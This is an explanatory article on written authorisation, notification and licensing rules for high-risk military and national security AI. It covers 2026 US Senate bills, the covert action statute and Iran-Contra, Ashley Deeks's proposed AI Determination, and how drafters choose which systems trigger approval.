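# Written authorisation and oversight requirements for high-risk AI

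## What a written authorisation requirement is, and the bills that propose one

A written authorisation requirement bars an organisation from developing, training or deploying a given kind of AI system until specified people have approved it in writing. Governments already use similar rules in other fields. In the United States, the president must sign a document called a finding before an agency carries out a covert action, and the law professor Ashley Deeks has proposed a comparable document for high-risk national security AI. In 2026 several US senators introduced bills that would write parts of the idea into military law, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

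A full written authorisation requirement has three parts: a justification, a sign-off and a notification. The written justification sets out why the organisation wants the system and what could go wrong with it. A named senior official signs off on that document and becomes answerable for the decision. The organisation then notifies a legislature of what it has approved. Bills often leave out one or more of these parts.

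### What the parts are for

The written justification is meant to make an agency deliberate before it uses an AI system. Otherwise, a tool can enter service without anyone deciding that it should. One team tries it, the trial goes well, other units copy the team, and a year later the organisation depends on it. Requiring a justification before the system is used means someone has to state what the system will do, what evidence shows that it does it, and what happens when it fails. An agency can meet this requirement with boilerplate, and much of the work of drafting the requirement is making that difficult.

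Recent evidence from the Pentagon suggests that good practice is not always followed when it is only recommended. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and "not a department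 instruction".

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when "don't know" may be a fair answer. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Still, the replies show a gap that a binding rule would address, because if an official had to approve a written monitoring plan before deployment, a team that answered "don't know" could not deploy until it had found out.

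Requiring an official to sign off on a military AI system establishes in advance who is responsible for the decision to use it. The work on such a system is spread across the company that trained the model, the office that bought it, the people who tested it and the commander who uses it. Without a sign-off, when something goes badly wrong, each of them can say, often truthfully, that someone else made the real decision. The requirement probably also changes behaviour before anything goes wrong, since an official who expects to defend a decision in public has a reason to read the file. But an official who takes all of the blame for a failure and gets little credit for a success may turn down systems that would have been worth having.

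Notification informs someone outside the organisation. The people who write the justification and the people who sign it work for the same organisation and usually want the same thing. Members of a legislative committee are under less pressure to agree, and they can ask questions, hold hearings, cut a budget or change the law, but only in response to things they know about.

The parts of the requirement depend on one another. A signature means little without a document recording what the official approved. A committee that learns only that a system exists cannot judge whether anyone thought about it. A justification that nobody has to sign is likely to end up like the 2021 memo.

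### Authorisation and its neighbours

Proposals for regulating AI often fail to distinguish between several rules that work quite differently. If a national coastguard wanted an AI system to pick which boats its patrols stop and search, a legislature worried about this could pass any of the following rules.

| Rule | When the coastguard may switch the system on | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation requirement | Once the head of the coastguard has approved it in writing | The head of the coastguard |
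| Notification | At any time, if it tells a legislative committee by the deadline | Nobody, under this rule |
| Disclosure | At any time, if it publishes a description of the system | Nobody, under this rule |
| Licensing | Once an outside regulator has granted a licence | The regulator |
| Prohibition | Never | The legislature, which has already refused |

Authorisation and licensing both make the coastguard wait for written approval. A licence comes from a regulator outside the coastguard, which can refuse without giving up anything it wants. Under an authorisation requirement, approval comes from the head of the coastguard, who may have asked for the system in the first place. The requirement therefore relies on the official's conscience, their concern for their career, and the chance that somebody else will read the file later. This makes it weaker than licensing, but also cheaper, since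 nobody has to build and staff a regulator.

Notification and disclosure differ in their audience. If the coastguard publishes how the system picks boats, smugglers can read it too. A committee can receive the same details in confidence, so proposals for secret programmes nearly always use notification rather than disclosure.

These boundaries move when a drafter adds exceptions. If the law makes the coastguard wait thirty days after notifying the committee, and gives the committee's objection some legal effect during that objection period, the notification requirement begins to resemble a veto. If the law bans the system but lets a minister waive the ban in writing for a stated period, the ban works in practice much like an authorisation requirement with a strong presumption against approval. A bill is therefore better judged by who can let the system go ahead, and what that person has to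 write down, than by its label.

### Two settings

Most detailed proposals cover governments' own use of AI, particularly for defence and intelligence. The legislature created the agencies involved, funds them, and can specify which official must sign an authorisation. It also usually knows roughly what a system is for, because agencies request tools for particular purposes, such as targeting or surveillance, rather than general-purpose AI. Oversight is difficult when a system is classified, because journalists, courts and the people it affects may never learn that it exists. That leaves a few legislators as the only outside check.

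A private company that develops a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability, poses nearly the opposite problem. The company's existence and products are public, though much of its engineering is not. Its senior managers answer to shareholders, so a legislature has to attach penalties to their signatures to make them meaningful. The company also decides to train the model before anyone can list what people will do with it, which makes it hard to write a justification based on a stated use. Partly for these reasons, bills aimed at developers tend to rely on licensing, testing or disclosure instead.

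The two settings overlap because governments buy frontier models from private companies. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), which draws on reporting by the trade outlet DefenseScoop, reports that four frontier developers received Pentagon contracts in 2025, worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but one well-known developer was not among them.

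### The Anthropic dispute and the three bills

That developer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Early in 2026 it began a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The dispute was still going on in October, The Vanguard USA reported.

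The dispute turned a contract term into a question for Congress. Whichever side one takes, a supplier's terms of service are an odd place to decide when a weapon may fire by itself. If the military may use a model for anything lawful, the limits have to come from law, but the main limits on these uses were the department's own policies, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Secretary Pete Hegseth had shown little interest in caution, and a department memo of January 2026 promised an "AI-first" force.

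Three Senate bills followed, all from Democrats.

- The AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), which Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced on 17 March, aims to put a few military uses of AI off limits, including killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation and mass surveillance at home.
- The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), which Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on 2 June, aims to make the department approve its most dangerous uses of AI in writing before it deploys them.
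- The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (S. 4707), which Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced on 8 June, aims to give autonomous weapons and military AI a statutory framework of testing, review and human judgement.

Slotkin's bill starts from prohibition, and Gillibrand's starts from authorisation in the strict sense. Coons and Reed's bill builds on procedures the department already has, which may help explain why it advanced furthest.

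### Where the bills stand

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill that Congress rarely fails to pass. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to the Coons-Reed bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text. Substantial portions came from a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

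A 2023 Pentagon directive already requires senior officials to review and approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The committee's draft would write that review process into law and add criteria for testing and evaluation, according to the Arms Control Association. A future secretary could then no longer drop the review by issuing a new directive. Officials would still depend on the quality of the tests when deciding whether to approve a weapon, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year cuts the proposed funding of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

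On other points, the committee's draft does not go as far as related bills. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target one. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. The committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it should not be read as an attempt to slow adoption.

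A requirement to notify Congress is harder to find in the bills. The Senate draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the House bill has a similar programme to identify, track, analyse and remediate AI problems across the department. These records could be very useful to the people who build and test the systems, but they would serve as notification only if someone had to send them to Congress. Even then, Congress would learn of failures after they happened, whereas under an authorisation requirement it would learn of the decision to deploy.

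Gillibrand's notification system now also appears in S. 5601, which she and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced on 29 September. According to DefenseScoop, it grew out of her June bill. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a developer that did. These companies would have to tell the department within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers. Many notification clauses lack such deadlines and named recipients. But the bill concerns the security of suppliers, so the committees would learn that a spy had stolen a model without being told under this bill about a decision to use that model for choosing targets. The bill went to the Senate Armed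 Services Committee.

The defence bill stalled over matters that have little to do with AI. The committee sent its draft to the Senate floor by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), and to the size of the budget. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206.

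Staff from the two chambers began to reconcile the texts in September, although the full Senate had never passed one. In the November elections Democrats won control of both chambers from January. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight still considered enactment likely, and its list of major disputes included total spending, Iran and shipbuilding but not AI. That is mildly encouraging for the Coons-Reed language, since negotiators have less reason to trade away an undisputed provision. But inclusion in the Senate draft does not guarantee inclusion in the final bill. The draft also authorises a new military command for autonomous systems, and by early December support for that in the final bill looked tenuous, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support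 Looks Tenuous*.

On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government past 11 December and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that negotiators were still at work and that Thune said the text might appear that weekend. As of 4 December, the codified weapons review was in the Senate committee's draft, but nobody outside the negotiations could say whether the compromise would include it. If the package fails, all of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors, who will then be in the majority, will have to reintroduce them.

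## The covert action statute and the proposal to copy it for AI

Decades before the 2026 bills, Congress wrote a full authorisation requirement for covert action. The president signs a finding that justifies and authorises the operation, and the intelligence committees of both chambers normally receive it before the operation starts. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposed this law as the model for a statute on high-risk national security AI.

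A covert action is an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Secretly paying a foreign newspaper to support a candidate would count. The definition excludes spying whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, and traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities.

The military exclusion is large. Explaining the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), negotiators from both chambers wrote that an operation is not covert if the government acknowledges it as its own, even when the government conceals its real purpose. So if the army picked targets with a secret AI system in a war that the United States was openly fighting, the president would not have to sign a finding. The law does cover tools that an agency uses in a covert action, as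 the Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress, has noted of cyber capabilities. Deeks's proposal is for high-risk uses of AI that this and other reporting laws miss.

### What the president must sign and report

The current rule is section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Before authorising a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president sets out this determination in a finding, which must meet several conditions.

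- It must be in writing. If the country has to act at once and there is no time to prepare a finding, someone must record the president's decision as the president makes it, and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours.
- It may not approve anything that has already happened, apart from action taken under that urgent procedure.
- It must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the government expects to use a third party, such as a foreign government or a private company.
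- It may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.

Section 3094, the next in the code, bars every agency from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. An official who goes ahead without a finding has therefore misspent public funds as well as skipped a procedure.

The president must then report the finding to the two intelligence committees in writing, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only a few congressional leaders. A president who gives no prior notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The committees cannot veto the action, because Congress specified in 1991 that the law does not require their approval.

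Once the action is under way, agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about it, including about significant failures. They must also hand over material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for the action. The president must report any significant change in the action, and any significant new undertaking under an existing finding, in the same way as the original finding. In 2010 Congress listed factors the president must consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant, including the risk to life, the money involved, any expansion of authority for research, development or operations, and the foreseeable diplomatic damage from a leak.

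No agency may carry out a covert action intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media in the United States, and a president cannot waive this ban by signing a finding.

### The versions of 1974 and 1980

Congress first regulated covert action by statute in 1974, after revelations about secret military operations in Southeast Asia and other intelligence activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2009), the Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action until the president had found that the operation was important to national security. The president also had to describe each operation to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase Congress did not define.

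In the mid-1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed further abuses by the intelligence agencies, and each chamber set up a permanent intelligence committee. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 extended the duty to notify Congress from the CIA to every agency, and normally required notice to those two committees before an operation began. President Carter's administration maintained that the Constitution sometimes allowed a president to withhold prior notice. Congress avoided a confrontation by adding a preamble that preserved whatever constitutional powers each branch had, and by keeping the requirement of notice in a "timely fashion" for cases without prior notice. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of a later congressional investigation, describes the result as a text that allowed the two sides to go on disagreeing.

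Senator Daniel Inouye, a former chairman of the Senate committee, thought at the time that a president could properly withhold prior notice only if the country was under attack and there was no time to consult, but Congress did not put his view into the statute.

### Iran-Contra

The compromise broke down within six years. Officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. They diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, while Congress prohibited military aid to the group. In November 1986 a Lebanese weekly reported the arms sales. The administration first denied the reports but admitted by the end of the month that they were true (Levin Center, 2022).

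The earliest missiles went through Israel, and it is unclear whether the president had approved these shipments. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), Reagan told a presidential inquiry first that he had, then that he had not, and finally that he did not know. In November 1985 the CIA took part in a further shipment, of HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, without a finding. In views added to the Iran-Contra committees' report, Senators David Boren and William Cohen suggested that CIA officers may have let this happen because they thought they were only helping with a programme of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's own advisory staff.

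The CIA then drafted a finding to authorise what it had already done. John Poindexter, who had just become national security adviser, presented it at the president's daily briefing on 5 December 1985. According to Poindexter, Reagan signed it.

- Poindexter had skipped the normal review. Both he and the attorney general, Edwin Meese, testified that nobody had consulted Meese.
- The finding mentioned no objective except trading arms for hostages.
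- The original went into a safe at the NSC. Nobody made copies, so the CIA and the other agencies never received one.
- Two days later the president and his senior advisers debated the arms sales, and the secretaries of state and defence argued strongly against them. Two of those present said that the finding never came up.

Poindexter tore up the finding on 21 November 1986. He said in testimony published by Brown University that he had thought it "a significant political embarrassment to the President". Reagan said he did not recall signing it, and his chief of staff, who was at the briefing, did not remember it either.

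Reagan signed another finding on 17 January 1986, approving direct sales to Iran. This time he decided not to tell Congress, which learned of the sales from the press ten months later. The administration said that a leak could endanger the hostages. The committees found no evidence for this, and pointed out that the administration had shared the information with Iranian and Israeli officials, private citizens without security clearances, and an Iranian intermediary who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. They concluded that the administration had kept quiet because it expected Congress to object, and that it might have dropped the plan if it had been required to disclose it.

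That is perhaps the best evidence for notification in the affair, though it rests on the committees' interpretation of other people's motives. It suggests that having to tell someone outside the executive can stop a bad plan, even when that person has no power to forbid it.

Informal promises did not help much. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the CIA director, William Casey, signed an agreement with the Senate committee in 1986 that promised prior notice when an ongoing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. He reportedly signed it several months after Reagan had signed the January finding. Officials also misled Congress about the Contras. Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane, assured committees in person and in writing that the NSC staff were obeying the law, according to excerpts from the committees' report at The American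 Presidency Project.

### What Congress changed in 1991

The investigating committees blamed the affair on individuals who had failed to observe the law, and did not find the law itself deficient. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* accordingly treats the 1991 act as writing into statute an established practice that needed little repair. That seems only partly right. The December finding broke with normal practice, but there was also a legal argument for keeping the January finding from Congress for ten months. In December 1986 a Justice Department memorandum by Charles Cooper concluded that "timely fashion", an undefined phrase from 1974, gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress.

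Congress repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment in 1991 and wrote much of the present statute. Most of the failures have a matching provision.

| What happened in 1985 and 1986 | What the law has required since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Reagan could not say whether he had approved the first shipments | The president must put a finding in writing |
| The December finding approved a shipment that had already gone | A finding may not approve past action |
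| The CIA joined in an NSC programme without a finding | A finding must name every agency with a significant part, and no agency may spend money without one |
| Private citizens and foreign intermediaries ran much of the operation | A finding must state whether third parties will take part |
| Poindexter destroyed the only copy of a finding | The chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy |
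| Reagan withheld the January finding for ten months | The president must report before the action starts or, failing that, "in a timely fashion", as under the 1980 law |

The last row shows the one failure that Congress did not fix. The investigating committees recommended that Congress be told within 48 hours of the president approving a finding, even in the rare cases where it could not be told beforehand, according to a copy of their recommendations in the Reagan Library. The Senate passed a bill with a 48-hour rule, but the House never voted on it. One argument against the rule was that a few operations could make notice within 48 hours impossible. It comes from a draft passage, quoted in White House notes in the same library, which also accepted that the administration had abused its power to withhold notice in 1985 and 1986.

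President George H. W. Bush vetoed a first version of the reforms in 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), eight months of secretive negotiations followed, in which the White House won weaker provisions on third parties. Bush wrote to the committees that when he did not give notice in advance, he expected to give it "within a few days", and that if he ever waited longer he would be relying on his constitutional powers. In the U.S. House of Representatives report, the negotiators defined "in a timely fashion" as "a few days", but admitted that this could not bind a president who really did have such powers. An AI bill that copied "in a timely fashion" would carry over the dispute about how long notice can be delayed.

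### Deeks's AI Determination

Deeks worked as a deputy legal adviser at the NSC before writing her 2023 article. She argued that an unsafe military or intelligence system mainly endangers the government that uses it, because it could derail that government's foreign policy or provoke another state to retaliate. She therefore wanted a statute that would require the president to approve the riskiest uses personally, give senior policymakers and lawyers a chance to debate them first, and ensure that Congress knew about them.

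The statute would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life. It would also cover tools whose unauthorised disclosure would pose a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. Both tests come nearly word for word from the 2010 list of factors in the covert action statute. Deeks gives four kinds of example:

- tools that could start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons autonomously;
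- tools that use physical force autonomously;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
- tools that could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

The tests do not clearly cover all the examples. A program that recommends whom to detain could fail both tests because it may not kill anyone or embarrass an ally, but Deeks clearly means to include it. A bill based on the article would need to add detention to the definition.

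For a covered tool, the president would first have to sign an AI Determination. In it, the president would briefly describe the tool, determine that its use is necessary to promote national security, identify the agencies that may use it, assess that the use would not violate the Constitution or US law, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. A covert action finding does not require weighing benefits against risks. This requirement is a useful addition because a tool can be necessary for a purpose and still be too unreliable to use.

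Soon after signing, the president would have to notify certain congressional committees. Congress could also require the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" about how the tool is being used, including significant failures and changes in use. Deeks suggests a ban on high-risk AI that is intended to influence American politics or is highly likely to do so. Including likely influence goes further than the covert action statute, which covers only intended influence. Her example is a deepfake that reaches American voters even though the agency never meant it to.

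If presidential signatures prove too onerous, she suggests that cabinet-level officials sign determinations for the tools their agencies deploy and submit those determinations to their agencies' oversight committees. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies might each get a separate statute, because they have different missions, legal powers and oversight committees.

Iran-Contra is a good guide to what the proposal still lacks. Deeks does not include a ban on retroactive determinations, a procedure for urgent cases or a bar on spending before signature. Notice would follow the president's signature, but it would not have to come before the tool is used. Congress got these same details wrong, or left them out, in 1974 and 1980. Deeks's article is a short sketch rather than a bill, so she may have left them for later.

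### The 2025 book and the 2026 talk

Deeks developed the proposal in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title refers to AI that nobody can fully explain, used inside agencies that work in secret. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) summarises the book's recommendations to Congress. They keep the framework statute and the reporting duties, and add a joint congressional committee on AI and a prohibition on AI in nuclear command and control. The prohibition is a change from the 2023 proposal, which listed a tool that could start the use of nuclear weapons among the things a president might approve.

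The book also proposes a notification rule modelled on the War Powers Resolution. Under that law, a president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional authorisation must notify Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces after 60 or 90 days unless Congress has approved the deployment by then. Deeks borrows only the notification rule. The withdrawal rule would be a much stronger check, because the activity must end if Congress does nothing, whereas a covert action can continue for years without a vote. An AI version would require a tool to be switched off after two or three months unless both chambers had voted to keep it.

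Deeks still supported presidential sign-off in the spring of 2026. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports a talk in which she recommended covert action law and foreign intelligence surveillance law as models. She argued that people who disagree about what the government should do can more easily agree on how it should decide. She also predicted that Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis pushed it further. The covert action rules of 1974 and 1991 support her prediction, since both followed a scandal.

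### Whether AI fits the model

Patel, who works on national security oversight at the Brennan Center, welcomes more reporting to Congress but doubts that the covert action model transfers easily to AI. She argues that such notification rules depend on "a discrete set of identifiable actions". A covert action has a target, a plan and a beginning, so a president can approve it in advance. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run in the background all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, and its developers may update it every few weeks. It is hard to say which of these events the president should approve or Congress should be told about.

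The contrast is a little too sharp, because a single finding can also authorise years of varied work, which is why each "significant undertaking" under an existing finding must be reported. An AI Determination could work the same way. The president would approve a use, such as proposing targets for air strikes in a given theatre with a human decision before each strike, and the agency would report again whenever that use changed significantly.

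The covert action tests for a significant change are poorly suited to AI. They mostly detect officials' decisions, such as spending more or taking on wider authority. A software update can change which targets a system proposes without any official deciding that it should, at almost no cost and under the same authority. A statute for AI would also need tests based on the system's measured performance.

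Speed causes a different problem. Deeks expects the United States to need cyber defences that respond faster than people can, and she worries that exchanges between two such systems could escalate into war almost by accident. Under the 48-hour rule for urgent findings, a president makes a decision in the emergency and completes the paperwork afterwards. An autonomous cyber tool might act without anyone making a decision during the emergency, so the determination would have to state beforehand what the tool may do and under what conditions.

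The number of systems is another difficulty. Suppose thirty of the Pentagon's AI systems met Deeks's test. A president would have to sign thirty determinations for that department alone, and if each use changed significantly twice a year, Congress would receive sixty further reports annually. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on how broadly the statute defined high-risk tools. Deeks's main answer is to keep the category narrow. In the interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she spoke of sign-off for "very high risk uses", on the recommendation of several agencies and their lawyers.

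A president could sign thirty documents, but the finding of December 1985 gives reason to doubt that each would get serious thought. It was one document at one morning briefing, and the president later could not remember it. Most of the useful work probably happens before the president sees a document, when officials from different agencies have to agree on the text and lawyers test it. Deeks expects that an AI statute would prompt the executive to set up a similar review, as several administrations have done for findings. However, the covert action statute does not require one, and Poindexter was able to leave it out. An AI statute could make the review a condition of a valid determination.

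Patel also asks whether the legislators receiving the reports would need case studies or simulations to understand a system, and whether they and their staff have the expertise to judge such material. In the interview, Alan Rozenshtein asked Deeks whether congressional oversight could address the workings of the AI itself, and she answered "probably not directly". She thought it could help indirectly. If committees regularly asked why a system had chosen one target over another, agencies would have a reason to acquire systems that produce explanations, though she conceded that those explanations may be made up. Congress could also cut off money for a system until it reached a set level of accuracy. The funding threat looks stronger than the committees' questions, because it depends on results that testers can measure.

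The Cabinet-level fallback would ease the volume problem, since each secretary would sign only for one department. It would also remove a safeguard that mattered in 1985, when the secretaries of state and defence heard about the arms sales and could object to them because the decision belonged to the president and involved more than one department. A defence secretary who could approve an AI system alone would not need to ask the secretary of state what would happen if another country found out about it.

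## Deciding which systems, stages and changes need authorisation

Drafters of a law that requires officials to get written approval must specify which systems it covers, at what stage work must stop until someone signs, and which later changes to a system need a new signature. The proposals use four kinds of trigger: the harm a system might cause, the job it does, its risk level, and the properties of the underlying model.

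### Expected harm

Deeks's proposed trigger is "a significant risk of loss of life" or serious diplomatic or military damage from a leak. It can cover uses that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law.

Her article does not specify who decides whether a tool meets the test. In practice the agency that wants the tool would decide first, since a president could hardly review every program in government. If the agency's lawyers concluded that the risk was not significant, they would send nothing to the White House, and neither the president nor Congress would learn that the question had come up. A statute could require agencies to record each conclusion and the reasons for it in writing, so that an inspector general could check it later.

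The test for "significant" also needs to specify a time period. If a tool makes one fatal mistake in every 10,000 recommendations, a headquarters that acts on 200 a day should expect a fatal mistake about every 50 days. An agency could leave this tool out if it assessed the risk per recommendation, which looks negligible, but would have to include it if it assessed the risk over a year of planned use. The test can also be too broad. It could cover a program that schedules blood deliveries to field hospitals, because people could die if the program failed, but few people would want the president to have to sign for it.

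The diplomatic half of the test has a narrower gap. It applies only to harm from unauthorised disclosure, so it does not cover a tool the government has already announced, no matter how much it alarms a neighbouring country.

### Listed uses

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* mostly avoids judgements about risk by listing uses. The defence secretary would have 180 days to set up a process for designating high-consequence applications, and would have to include five categories:

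- choosing targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one;
- "support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations";
- cyber operations "intended or reasonably likely to create effects outside" the department's own systems;
- autonomous weapon systems, including those that an operator supervises and can stop;
- certain analysis of individual Americans at home, such as tracking their movements or giving them threat scores.

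The secretary could add any other category that presented "a material risk of death, serious bodily harm, unlawful use of force" or one of several other dangers. This catch-all is itself an expected-harm test, and it expressly covers danger from misuse as well as malfunction.

Congress would therefore decide on the five named categories, and the secretary would decide on everything else. Officials would still have to recognise that their tool belongs on the list. But a list is preferable, mainly because an auditor can check what a tool is for much more easily than how likely it is to kill someone.

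Any list will miss things, and this one's five categories omit detention, even though another section of the bill would make it department policy that AI may not replace human judgement about detention. A tool that recommended which people to detain abroad would need written approval only if the secretary added it to the list. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application also mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations and mission-critical logistics, but the mandatory list omits both, so a secretary could argue that including them is optional. The bill elsewhere bans AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, but an official who read only the list's nuclear entry might think that an under secretary could approve such a use.

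The phrase "in support of" is broad. Analysts who choose targets may use AI to translate intercepted messages, search maps or edit a briefing, and each of these tools arguably supports a lethal decision. Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) uses narrower wording, covering AI that helps to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action", none of which a translation program does. However, the bill applies this wording only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a drafter who wanted to cover intelligence software would have to copy the verbs without the limit to weapons.

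### Risk levels

Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* sets two levels of risk, and the defence secretary assigns each system to one. An autonomous weapon is Level 1 if it "poses little to no risk to human life or safety" when it fails to act as designed, and Level 2 if that risk is "moderate to high".

The bill has a separate test for an "artificial intelligence capability", a term it does not define. A capability is Level 2 if it uses data that the Privacy Act or federal health privacy rules protect, or if its failure "would severely affect the ability of the Department to perform the designated mission". Level 1 covers capabilities whose failure poses "little to no risk" to data or operational support. A capability whose failure would moderately damage a mission fits neither level.

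This test also takes little account of people outside the department. Software that screens foreign travellers at a checkpoint could wrongly send hundreds of them for interrogation without disrupting the checkpoint, and officials might rate that software Level 1. A payroll chatbot would be Level 2 because it handles protected personal data.

The level makes little difference under the bill, which requires the same reviews at both levels and adds only a privacy assessment for Level 2 capabilities. Levels are useful when they let officials spend less time on minor systems and more on dangerous ones, which requires different duties at each level.

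Congress has already enacted a similar rule for assessing AI, though not for authorising it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a provision of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Pentagon to set assessment levels by "ultimate use case-based risk", a phrase the provision doesn't define. The department must assess every "major" AI system, defined as one that at least 500 people in the department use each year, excluding systems still solely in research, development or testing. A user count is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, might have only a few users.

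### Properties of the model

Some rules for private developers depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

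The calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = operations per second per chip × number of chips × seconds of training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible working rate for a modern AI chip. Together, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the developer would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

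A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can apply the rule in advance without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model will be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on roughly these grounds. It accepts that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover what a system can do only after training or even deployment. The calculation depends on the developer's own records, however, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact figure.

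Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can preserve much of the large model's performance. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The developer who spent 29 days reaching 10²⁵ operations could fine-tune the model in under seven hours.

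Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a model does when it answers. The same model can solve harder problems if it works through them at length, or if it produces many answers and a program selects the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

This research mostly explains how a capable model can stay below a threshold, not how many do. *Beyond Training* still describes thresholds as a useful pre-screen, which seems right because a very large training run is a good reason to test the resulting model. But compute would work badly as the main trigger for military authorisation, because a small image classifier that picks out vehicles for a missile could fall far below any threshold, while a huge model that answers questions about leave allowances could exceed it.

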